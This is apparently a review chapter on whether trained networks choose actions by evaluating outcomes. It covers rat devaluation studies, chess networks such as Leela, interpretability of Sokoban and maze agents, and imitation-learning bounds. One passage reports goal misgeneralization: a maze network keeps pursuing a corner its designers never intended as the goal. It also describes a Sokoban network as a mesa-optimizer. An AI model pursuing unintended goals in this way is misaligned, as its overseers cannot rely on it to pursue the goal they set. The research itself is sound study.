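An overtrained rat may keep pressing because it hasn't learned that the pellets are bad, which is why Adams and Dickinson checked the strength of the aversions. It may also keep pressing because the pellets are still worth something to it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which cues associated with a reward prompt people or animals to respond for it. Weak devaluation, such as satiety, left these responses intact, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

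Forward evaluation may also apply to a whole sequence of actions. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) discusses the idea that a habit is a fixed series of actions that a goal-directed process selects as a unit. A rat might then evaluate the result of going to the lever and pressing it several times, but not reconsider before each press.

If the experimenter can exclude these possibilities, a rat that fails the test was not using forward evaluation of that food when it pressed the lever. It may still have been using a stored value, because a rat that follows the value rule also fails. The overtrained rat can therefore be accepted as an animal that gets its food without evaluating outcomes if only forward evaluation counts. If stored values count too, the case needs evidence from tests that, unlike this one, give feedback, such as Collins's finding that people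 repeated their mistakes.

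## Chess networks that choose a move without search

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Psychologists have to infer what an overtrained rat has stored, but researchers can influence what a network stores by choosing what to train it on. Chess suits this kind of experiment because strong players can supply the training examples and a game usually takes dozens of decisions, each dependent on earlier ones.

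Most strong chess programs search. They generate possible lines of play, score the final positions, and choose the move that leads to the best position the opponent can't prevent. An endgame table makes search unnecessary once only seven pieces are left, but a full game starts with 32 and soon reaches positions that have never occurred.

### Three ways to learn from Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a network could reproduce without searching. They took positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site, and had the search program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. The data set, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scored moves. Scoring them one after another would have taken 8,864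 days.

The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict one of three targets.

| Target | What the network predicts | How the program picks a move |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | The chance of winning after a given move | It scores every legal move and plays the highest |
| State value | The chance of winning from a given position | It works out the position after each legal move and plays the one that is worst for the opponent |
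| Best move | The move that Stockfish scored highest | It plays the move with the highest predicted probability |

The action-value program uses stored values to choose moves. The state-value program also evaluates one step ahead, like a program that reads distances from an endgame table. The best-move program is an example of behavior cloning and the only one of the three that might be a direct policy.

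The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points. The network also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

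The network estimates how the game will turn out after every legal move, and the program plays the move with the best estimate. The program still evaluates outcomes, though without search, so this result doesn't prove that a system can play excellent chess without evaluating them.

### Why copying moves gave weaker play

In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues compared the three targets by training a 9-million-parameter network on each, using 40 million data points per network, and having the networks play one another. The state-value network finished 264 Elo points above the best-move network, and the action-value network finished 252 above it. A lead of 250 points corresponds to scoring about 81 percent. When the three networks were instead trained on the same games, the action-value network had roughly 30 times as many labels as the others, and its lead over the best-move network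 grew to 492 points.

The researchers' main explanation is that a best-move label carries less information than action-value labels. Suppose a position has three legal moves, with winning chances of 60, 59 and 10 percent. Action-value labels record all three numbers, while the best-move label records only that the first move is best and doesn't distinguish the second move, which is nearly as good, from the blunder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would close if the network learned from Stockfish's full distribution over moves, but they did not test this.

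The value network may also do better because it uses more computation. It runs once for every legal move, or about 30 times per turn, while a best-move network runs once. The experiment doesn't separate this advantage from that of richer labels. In either case, the gap is better evidence that best moves are a poor training signal than that a player needs values to choose a move.

Two other programs support this reading. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same method. Each has a network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for every move, and the value output predicts the result of the game. Ruoss and colleagues ran each program in three ways and rated the resulting versions in one tournament.

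| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | Both outputs, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

"Value output only" means that the program tries each legal move and compares the predicted results, so it again needs many runs of the network. Value output only beat the policy output in both programs, and search added more than 400 points over that. Still, Leela's policy output, which predicts no results, did about as well as the largest action-value network, which scored 2299 in the same tournament. The comparison is loose because Leela had different training data and could use the history of the game.

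### Shuffled pieces and won games

Stored values are less reliable in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, the pieces move as usual, but those behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The action-value network with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 against other programs at ordinary chess but only 1539 at Fischer random.

The value networks also had trouble finishing games they were winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as a 100 percent chance of winning. The network also sorts chances into 128 equal bins, so several winning moves often fall into the top one. In one game, the network passed over a mate in three and played a move that led to mate in five. Since it has no memory of its last move, it could then switch to another plan, and it sometimes drew or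 lost.

An endgame table that records wins without distances has the same defect. Best-move labels would not have removed it, because the researchers broke ties between equally good moves arbitrarily. To remedy it, they had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave all five more than a 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The system with the 2895 rating therefore used search in games that were nearly won.

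The aimless play is also evidence that the values control the choice, since it appears only when the values become equal.

### How Leela learns from its own search

Leela's policy output is a better candidate for competence without evaluation than the action-value network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how it learns. Leela plays games against itself, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. At each branch, a search of the AlphaZero type follows the move with the largest value of

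Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average predicted result of the positions already explored after that move, P is the probability the policy output gives the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Early on, the search mostly follows the policy. As visits to the move accumulate, the second term shrinks and the predicted results matter more.

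Leela then plays the move with the most visits. Its developers train the policy output to predict each move's share of the visits, and the value output to predict the game's result. If a search of 400 visits gave 210, 185 and 5 visits to the three moves in the earlier example, the policy targets would be 0.525, 0.4625 and 0.0125. Unlike a best-move label, these shares show that the second move was nearly as good as the first. But they don't show how good either was, because two equally hopeless moves would also split the visits about evenly.

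The policy output is thus an amortized policy. The search compared outcomes during training, and the program that plays from the policy output alone does no search. It still passes each position through 15 layers of computation, which could include some form of evaluation.

### Look-ahead inside the policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs that Leela's policy network considers future moves. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

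Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this directly. Their method is called activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the board that ruins the solution but hardly affects the weaker network's choice.
2. Run Leela on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original board, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
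4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The network moves information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the player's second move to the landing square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the attention value for that connection to zero, leaving the network's other roughly 1.5 million attention values in place. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to about 18 percent. Other heads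 follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to help represent what a piece could do after a future move.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from the network's activations, and it predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. The patching and the severed connection are stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses this information. All these results come from difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

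Cruz (2025) extended the finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, detecting traces of the player's fourth move, seven moves ahead counting the opponent's replies. A probe identified this move poorly, but better than it did from an untrained network. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. In a smaller set of puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other.

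In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation into small features and found the 100 that most affected each candidate move. For the top two moves in a position, the two sets of features overlapped by 7.05 percent on average, and by 1.63 percent when the network strongly favored one move.

Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about rival moves, and it does resemble a search that considers several candidates. But Leela computes a move's score from the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so different moves would have largely separate pathways even if the network predicted no results for any of them.

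There is therefore good evidence that these networks look ahead, at least in tactical positions. It is less clear whether they evaluate outcomes when they do so. A network could represent a likely continuation and use it to raise the probability of the first move without computing how good the final position is.

### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues found a large class of positions in which the network's chosen move does not match its look-ahead. At each stage of the network, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and read the policy output to see which move ranked highest. Playing strength generally rose with depth, from a rating of 351 for the input alone to 1670 just before the last layer and 2268 for the full network.

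In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some middle layer but not in its final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. In one, the winning move gives up a rook. Its probability was 88 percent in layer 10 and 61 percent just before the last layer, but 12 percent in the final output, where a safer rook move ranked first with 40 percent.

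The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, the landing square of the player's second move still had an outsized effect, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 still lowered the probability of the correct move. A probe identified the second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

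The correct move led to a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network played a quiet move instead. This suggested that the late layers favor safe play. To measure this tendency, the researchers took formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these scores. The later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

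The researchers then tested whether this preference caused the errors. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the network's activations that made it give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions in the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general set of 10,000, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped far less.

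When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average, so a bad training target can't explain the errors. Favoring cautious moves probably works well in ordinary games, and the network carries this over to rare positions where it fails. Removing the last layer would be a poor fix because the network plays far worse without it.

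### When policy and value disagree

Sandmann and colleagues also applied the value output to the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move the higher chance of winning. A program that tried both moves and compared their values would have solved nearly all of these puzzles.

The policy output and the output that predicts the result use the same 15 layers, but they can rank the same two moves in opposite orders. So the policy output doesn't simply choose the move with the best predicted result. This is direct evidence that a network can contain a good evaluator and still choose its moves in another way.

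The 97.0 percent figure comes from running the network again on positions that the researchers had already advanced by one move, so it does not show that the network predicted the win and then disregarded it when choosing a move. In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, the value output gave a 4.5 percent chance of winning before the sacrifice and 97.9 percent after it. During the run that chose the move, the middle layers favored the winning move while the value output still rated the position as probably lost.

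Lin and colleagues describe a simpler failure. In a position where White can give checkmate at once, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the mating move's probability to 91.7 percent. A program that predicted and scored the result of each move would find the mate with the pawn still on the board.

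None of this shows that the network has a direct policy. Its preference for moves that leave the king safe could be a crude evaluation of where those moves lead, or a response to patterns already on the board. The steering experiment shows that the preference affects which move the network chooses, but Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements it.

Lin and colleagues found two features in the last layer that track the value output. One is active mainly when the predicted value is very high, and the other when it is very low. But the last layer feeds both the value and policy outputs, so these features may affect only the value prediction. To show that they affect the move, someone would have to change them and find that the policy output changes too.

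### The strongest policies without search

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a new Leela network on search visits and game results. When it picked moves by its policy output, in a single run, it reached a rating of 2374, against 2299 for the largest action-value network from ChessBench. The new network's design also suited the geometry of the board better, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether richer labels close the gap. Choosing by its value output still gave better play, at 2466, but took about 20 times as much computation.

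Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took this network beyond copying a search. It played against itself without search, and the researchers adjusted it with a policy-gradient rule, like the one that might explain a rat's habits. In place of the reward, the rule used

A = (1 − v after the move) − v before the move

where v is the expected score for the player whose turn it is, counting a draw as half a win. Subtracting from 1 converts the opponent's score back into the player's own. If v is 0.50 before the move and 0.40 for the opponent afterwards, then A is 0.10, and the move becomes more likely in future.

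Training therefore uses values, but the finished program picks its moves from the policy output alone. Hayden and Niv favor the same arrangement, the actor-critic model, for the brain. The program's improvement was small. The best version gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and against the original it won 361 games, lost 321 and drew 318.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version only on puzzles. It solved 96.8 percent of a large set, up from 93.85 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points. Solving puzzles and playing well are therefore partly separate skills. Most research on Leela's internals uses tactical puzzles, so its findings may explain only part of how the network plays a whole game.

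The original network's accuracy also fell as checkmate became more distant:

| Moves to forced mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks because the ratings come from fast online games and tournaments between programs. Nobody has tested the networks against people in slow games.

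### Networks trained only to copy moves

To find out whether competent play requires value information, researchers need a network trained only to predict moves. Leela's layers also learn to predict results, and the action-value network learns only values.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters on ChessBench's best moves. It reached a Lichess rating of 1550, better than about 48 percent of players. This rating isn't comparable with the action-value network's 2895, because the games were faster, the opponents were different, and the program could play illegal moves, though it almost never did so in ordinary chess.

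The copying network chose legal moves much more reliably than good ones. The researchers tested it on boards with up to 15 knights, far outside anything in the training data. It chose a legal move 90.2 percent of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2.0 percent of the time.

In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, the network's Lichess rating was 1571, about the same as in ordinary chess. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished fifth, down from third in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffled start handicaps both the network and the people on Lichess because both rely on remembered openings, while Stockfish searches as usual.

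The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network had no input that could represent this goal. It finished last but won 76 of its 250 games as Black against weakened opponents. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so these wins don't show that the network adapted to the new goal.

A network trained to copy Stockfish's moves might still contain value estimates. Stockfish chose those moves by comparing winning chances, so estimating those chances could help the network predict the moves. Neither the network's playing strength nor its rate of legal moves can show whether it does this.

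A convincing test would use a probe to estimate the chance of winning from the network's activations. The experimenter would then change the activations to lower the probe's estimate for the favored move, without altering other information about the board. If the network switched to another move, its choice would depend on a value that nobody had trained it to compute. If it kept playing the same move, that would be evidence for a direct policy, though the network might store values in a form the probe missed.

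## Networks trained by reward to solve Sokoban and mazes

Leela's policy output was trained on the results of a search, so its training already contained a planner. Other researchers have trained networks by reward alone, with no search to copy, and examined their internals to see whether they had learned to plan.

Many of them use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes. To move a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box in a corner is stuck there. A box against the outer wall can only slide along that wall. If there is no free target along it, the player can keep moving but can no longer solve the level.

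Boxes can also block each other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level in which a network starts by pushing box C one square to the right. When it then tries to put box A on its target, it blocks box B's path to B's target. The network can solve the level if it places A first.

### A network without a built-in planner

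In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid, including the outer wall. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every move.

The network has three layers, each with 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. Small sets of weights, called kernels, update each square's numbers based on their current values and those of neighboring squares. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its numbers over to the next move. No part of this design simulates or compares moves.

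After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 percent of new levels. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved 56, 57 and 84 percent.

The researchers also made the trained network process the starting board for up to ten steps before its first move. This raised its success on harder levels by about 5 percent. A simpler network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

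Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behavior, such as making good use of extra thinking time, rather than by mechanism. Their results therefore left open whether anything inside the network compares outcomes.

### Reading and altering the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the network and used probes to read two predictions for every square of the board:

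- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, so it could do little to compute the answer itself. It still did far better than a similar probe that received the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

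As the network computed, it extended several routes at a time, some forward from boxes and others backward from targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers, the predictions became more accurate. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence consists of individual examples.

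Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. On hard levels, the readable plan improved by 0.96 points per step during these loops, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.60 in similar steps outside them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops.

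To test whether the plan affects behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same changes with random patterns.

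| Layer altered | Player took the long route | Same, random patterns | Box took the long route | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type. Taufeeque and colleagues ran their test on standard difficult levels. When they altered the direction planned for a box, the network followed the change 49.3 percent of the time. It tended to resist pushes that would get the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5 percent. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

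A network without a built-in planner can therefore learn to form a plan and act on it. The remaining question is whether it evaluates the plan.

### Following one plan

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others moves 10 to 50 steps away. This separation lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

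The network solved 57.6 percent fewer levels when the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and 10.5 percent fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

One of their examples is a 20-by-20 level with a misleading corridor. The network begins with short pieces of path beside the box and the target. The kernels that take the board as input produce these pieces, and no kernel scores anything at this point.

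Other kernels then extend each piece one square at a time. A strong kernel continues a path in the same direction, and a weaker one starts a turn. The path growing backward from the target reaches a junction, where it can go straight up or turn left. It goes up because the kernel for straight lines is stronger. These kernels contain information about how boxes move, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to the part of a planning program that predicts the result of each action. But extending a path does not involve judging where it leads.

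The path turns a corner and runs into a wall. The wall square produces a negative number, which the extension kernels spread back along the path just as they spread positive numbers. At the junction, the upward route weakens, and the route to the left grows and eventually meets the path coming from the box.

To check this explanation, the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. The researchers made similar changes in cases from 512 other levels where a path had suddenly faded beside a negative square. These changes stopped the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones.

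Dropping a blocked route is a simple kind of evaluation. The network rejects the route because of where it would lead, before moving any box. However, the negative number only marks the route as impossible and can't rank two routes that both work.

### Choosing between two open routes

When two routes are open to a box, the network's kernels make the competing directions suppress each other. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.50 at the box's square and "right" has 0.48, and at each update each direction gains half its own strength and loses half the other's. The gap doubles with each update, so after five updates "down" is at 0.81 and "right" is at 0.17. The real kernels are more complicated, but they also turn a small lead into a large one. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

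So the network compares its options at this step. To find out what the strengths measure, the researchers gave it two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, that each needed two more squares to reach it. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter.

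The strengths therefore depend on how soon and how strongly a path connects, not on its length. This rarely matters in normal play, because paths grow one square at a time and a shorter one usually connects first. Similarly, water poured into a maze comes out by the shortest route first, although nothing measures the routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the path activations analogous to a value function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation or action. The analogy fits in that the activations give each direction at each square a strength, and the network selects the strongest. But an ordinary value function estimates future reward, and the path strengths don't reflect the 0.1 points that training deducted for every move. Unlike the maze walker's learned numbers, they also aren't stored, because the network computes them anew for each level.

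After the network has compared routes and selected one, separate channels only read off that route's direction at the player's current square and pass it to the output. Altering the last of these channels changed the move as intended 99.7 percent of the time.

### Does the trained network need its value output?

Like Leela, the network has a policy output and a value output, but its value output predicts the total reward still to come. Guez and colleagues trained it with a policy-gradient rule that used g − v in place of the reward, where g is an estimate of the reward that followed a move and v is the value output's prediction. For example, if v is 6, training makes the move more likely when g is 8 and less likely when g is 5. Subtracting v makes learning less noisy.

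After training, the network's moves come from the policy output. Nothing in the network uses the value output, so deleting the value output would not change any move.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the entire final stage, which produces both outputs, with simple probes that read the next move from the last layer. On medium-difficulty levels, the probes gave the same move as the original network 77.9 percent of the time. With the probes, the network could play on boards too large for the original final stage, and it solved some levels with three to four times the area of those in training.

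The researchers checked whether the layers contain values that guide the plan. A probe that read all the squares together could reproduce the value output almost perfectly. But a probe given only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well, and probes on single squares showed no sign of separate values for rival plans. The researchers think the probe was probably counting the squares that the player still had to cross. If so, the network derives its value prediction from the plan rather than using values to choose the plan.

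### How much does the Sokoban network evaluate?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their later paper describes a process much like a search from both ends and presents the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The two conclusions are closer than they look because the path channels let pieces of rival plans compete directly, without the separate number for each complete plan that the researchers had searched for and not found.

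The later evidence supports a limited form of forward evaluation for the route of a single box. The network extends candidate routes, drops those that hit walls, and keeps one that reaches a target. The strength of each route depends on what the network predicts about it, and that strength decides the move, though a strict reader might not count this competition between routes as scoring. Even so, the process is closer to forward evaluation than anything researchers have demonstrated in Leela's look-ahead.

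The evidence that the network evaluates outcomes is much weaker for the main outcome, getting all four boxes onto targets. The network plans for each box separately, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. They can't explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another, and they haven't labeled 21 of its channels, some of which may help it avoid deadlocks. Extra computation does make the network less likely to push its first box too early, so its plans for different boxes must affect one another, but nobody has found a score for the whole level inside the network.

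The mechanism also limits how far ahead the network can plan. Activations fade as a path grows, and on large boards the plan breaks down after 10 to 15 squares. In one family of levels with long zigzag corridors, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, no matter how long it waited. Multiplying some of its weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. On a 40-by-40 board, a factor of 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop from which it could not backtrack.

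The researchers found the same main parts in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but all five networks had the same design. A network without memory between moves also had a readable plan, but this plan did not improve from one move to the next.

### The cheese-seeking maze network

The Sokoban experiments change a route but not its destination. Other researchers had earlier tried to change the destination of a network that moves through mazes.

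*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes how a trained system can stay competent in new situations but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a network for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they later put the cheese in random places, the network still went to the corner.

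Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them and often went toward the corner in the rest.

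The network was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was short, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A planner that counted steps would have no reason to use straight-line distance, so the network's tendency to go to the cheese seems to depend partly on how near the cheese looks.

### Editing the position of the cheese

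A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels and 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the network mainly through the cheese's position, though other information in them has some effect.

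The researchers then tried a much smaller edit, setting a single activation in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The network often went toward that spot instead of the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability that the network would take each correct step on the direct route to the chosen square, then took the geometric mean over the route. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores are average probabilities per step, not success rates for whole routes. At 0.695 per step, a network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 2.6 percent of the time, though it could still make a detour and arrive later.

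Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in some other way. The edits were less effective when the chosen square was far from the route to the top right corner.

This is partial retargeting. Changing one number made the network use the same maze-solving skill to head for a new destination, so the network has a target representation. This doesn't show that the network compares routes. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares, and the network only has to avoid wrong turns along it.

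### The habit of heading for the corner

Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. Across 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Adding the difference had no effect. The network's tendency to head for the corner was harder to change by editing activations.

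They made a similar pattern for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached higher at the top right. Adding this pattern made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting the pattern did not make the network less likely to go there.

The researchers could therefore remove much of the attraction to cheese but not the tendency to go to the corner. That tendency may be a direct policy, such as going up and right wherever the walls allow, with no separate target to remove. The failed subtraction is only weak evidence for this, because the subtracted pattern may have missed the relevant activations.

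Retraining is another way to deal with the corner habit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a new version of the same task, in which edits to the training mazes can move the cheese to a random position. Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all the mazes. A network that always goes to the corner would have high regret in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

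The Sokoban network may also have an editable target. Eight of its channels mainly mark the target squares, and its backward paths start from those squares. An experimenter could try to edit these channels and the first segments of the paths so that they indicate an empty square, then see whether the network pushes a box there.

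## Language models and robots trained to copy long tasks

While the Sokoban and maze networks learned from rewards, the chess network learned without them, by copying Stockfish's best moves. This method, called behavior cloning, doesn't require a network to estimate outcomes, so cloned policies are a natural place to look for competence without outcome evaluation. But theory long suggested that such policies would do badly at long tasks.

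### How small errors grow

Suppose a learner follows the planner through the maze several times. The planner never enters a dead end, so the learner never sees how to leave one. After one wrong turn, the learner is in a corridor where it has no example to copy, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over situations that the demonstrator visits. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

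cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

The horizon is squared because a longer task gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. Suppose a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers, so every step from its first mistake onward is bad. It would average 4.9 bad steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

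Some tasks fail completely after one mistake. On such a task with 1,000 steps, a policy that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

Language models have the same problem, because they are trained to predict each word from the correct earlier words but in use have to continue from their own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of this kind by Kääriäinen. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 during training, his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

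### Learning to recover

Many tasks are more forgiving. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues proved that

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε

If the planner can repair any wrong turn in six steps, then u is 6. Over 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss is at most 6, compared with at most 1,000 under the older bound.

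However, ε now has to be the error rate in the situations that the copy itself gets into. Ordinary demonstrations don't cover these, so the researchers proposed a training method called DAgger:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.

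Ross and colleagues used this method to train one policy to steer a car in a racing game from a human's demonstrations, and another to play Super Mario Bros. from a planner's. The Mario policy is an amortized policy, and its training included how to recover from bad situations that the planner would not have got into.

Asking the demonstrator what to do doesn't help when a mistake can't be repaired. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, DAgger and similar methods need as many demonstrations as plain behavior cloning.

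### When length need not hurt

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which a longer task doesn't require more demonstrations. They train the policy with log loss, a penalty of −log p when the policy gave probability p to the demonstrator's action. The penalties for a demonstration add up to −log of the probability that the policy would have chosen every action in it, so each complete demonstration works as a single test of the policy.

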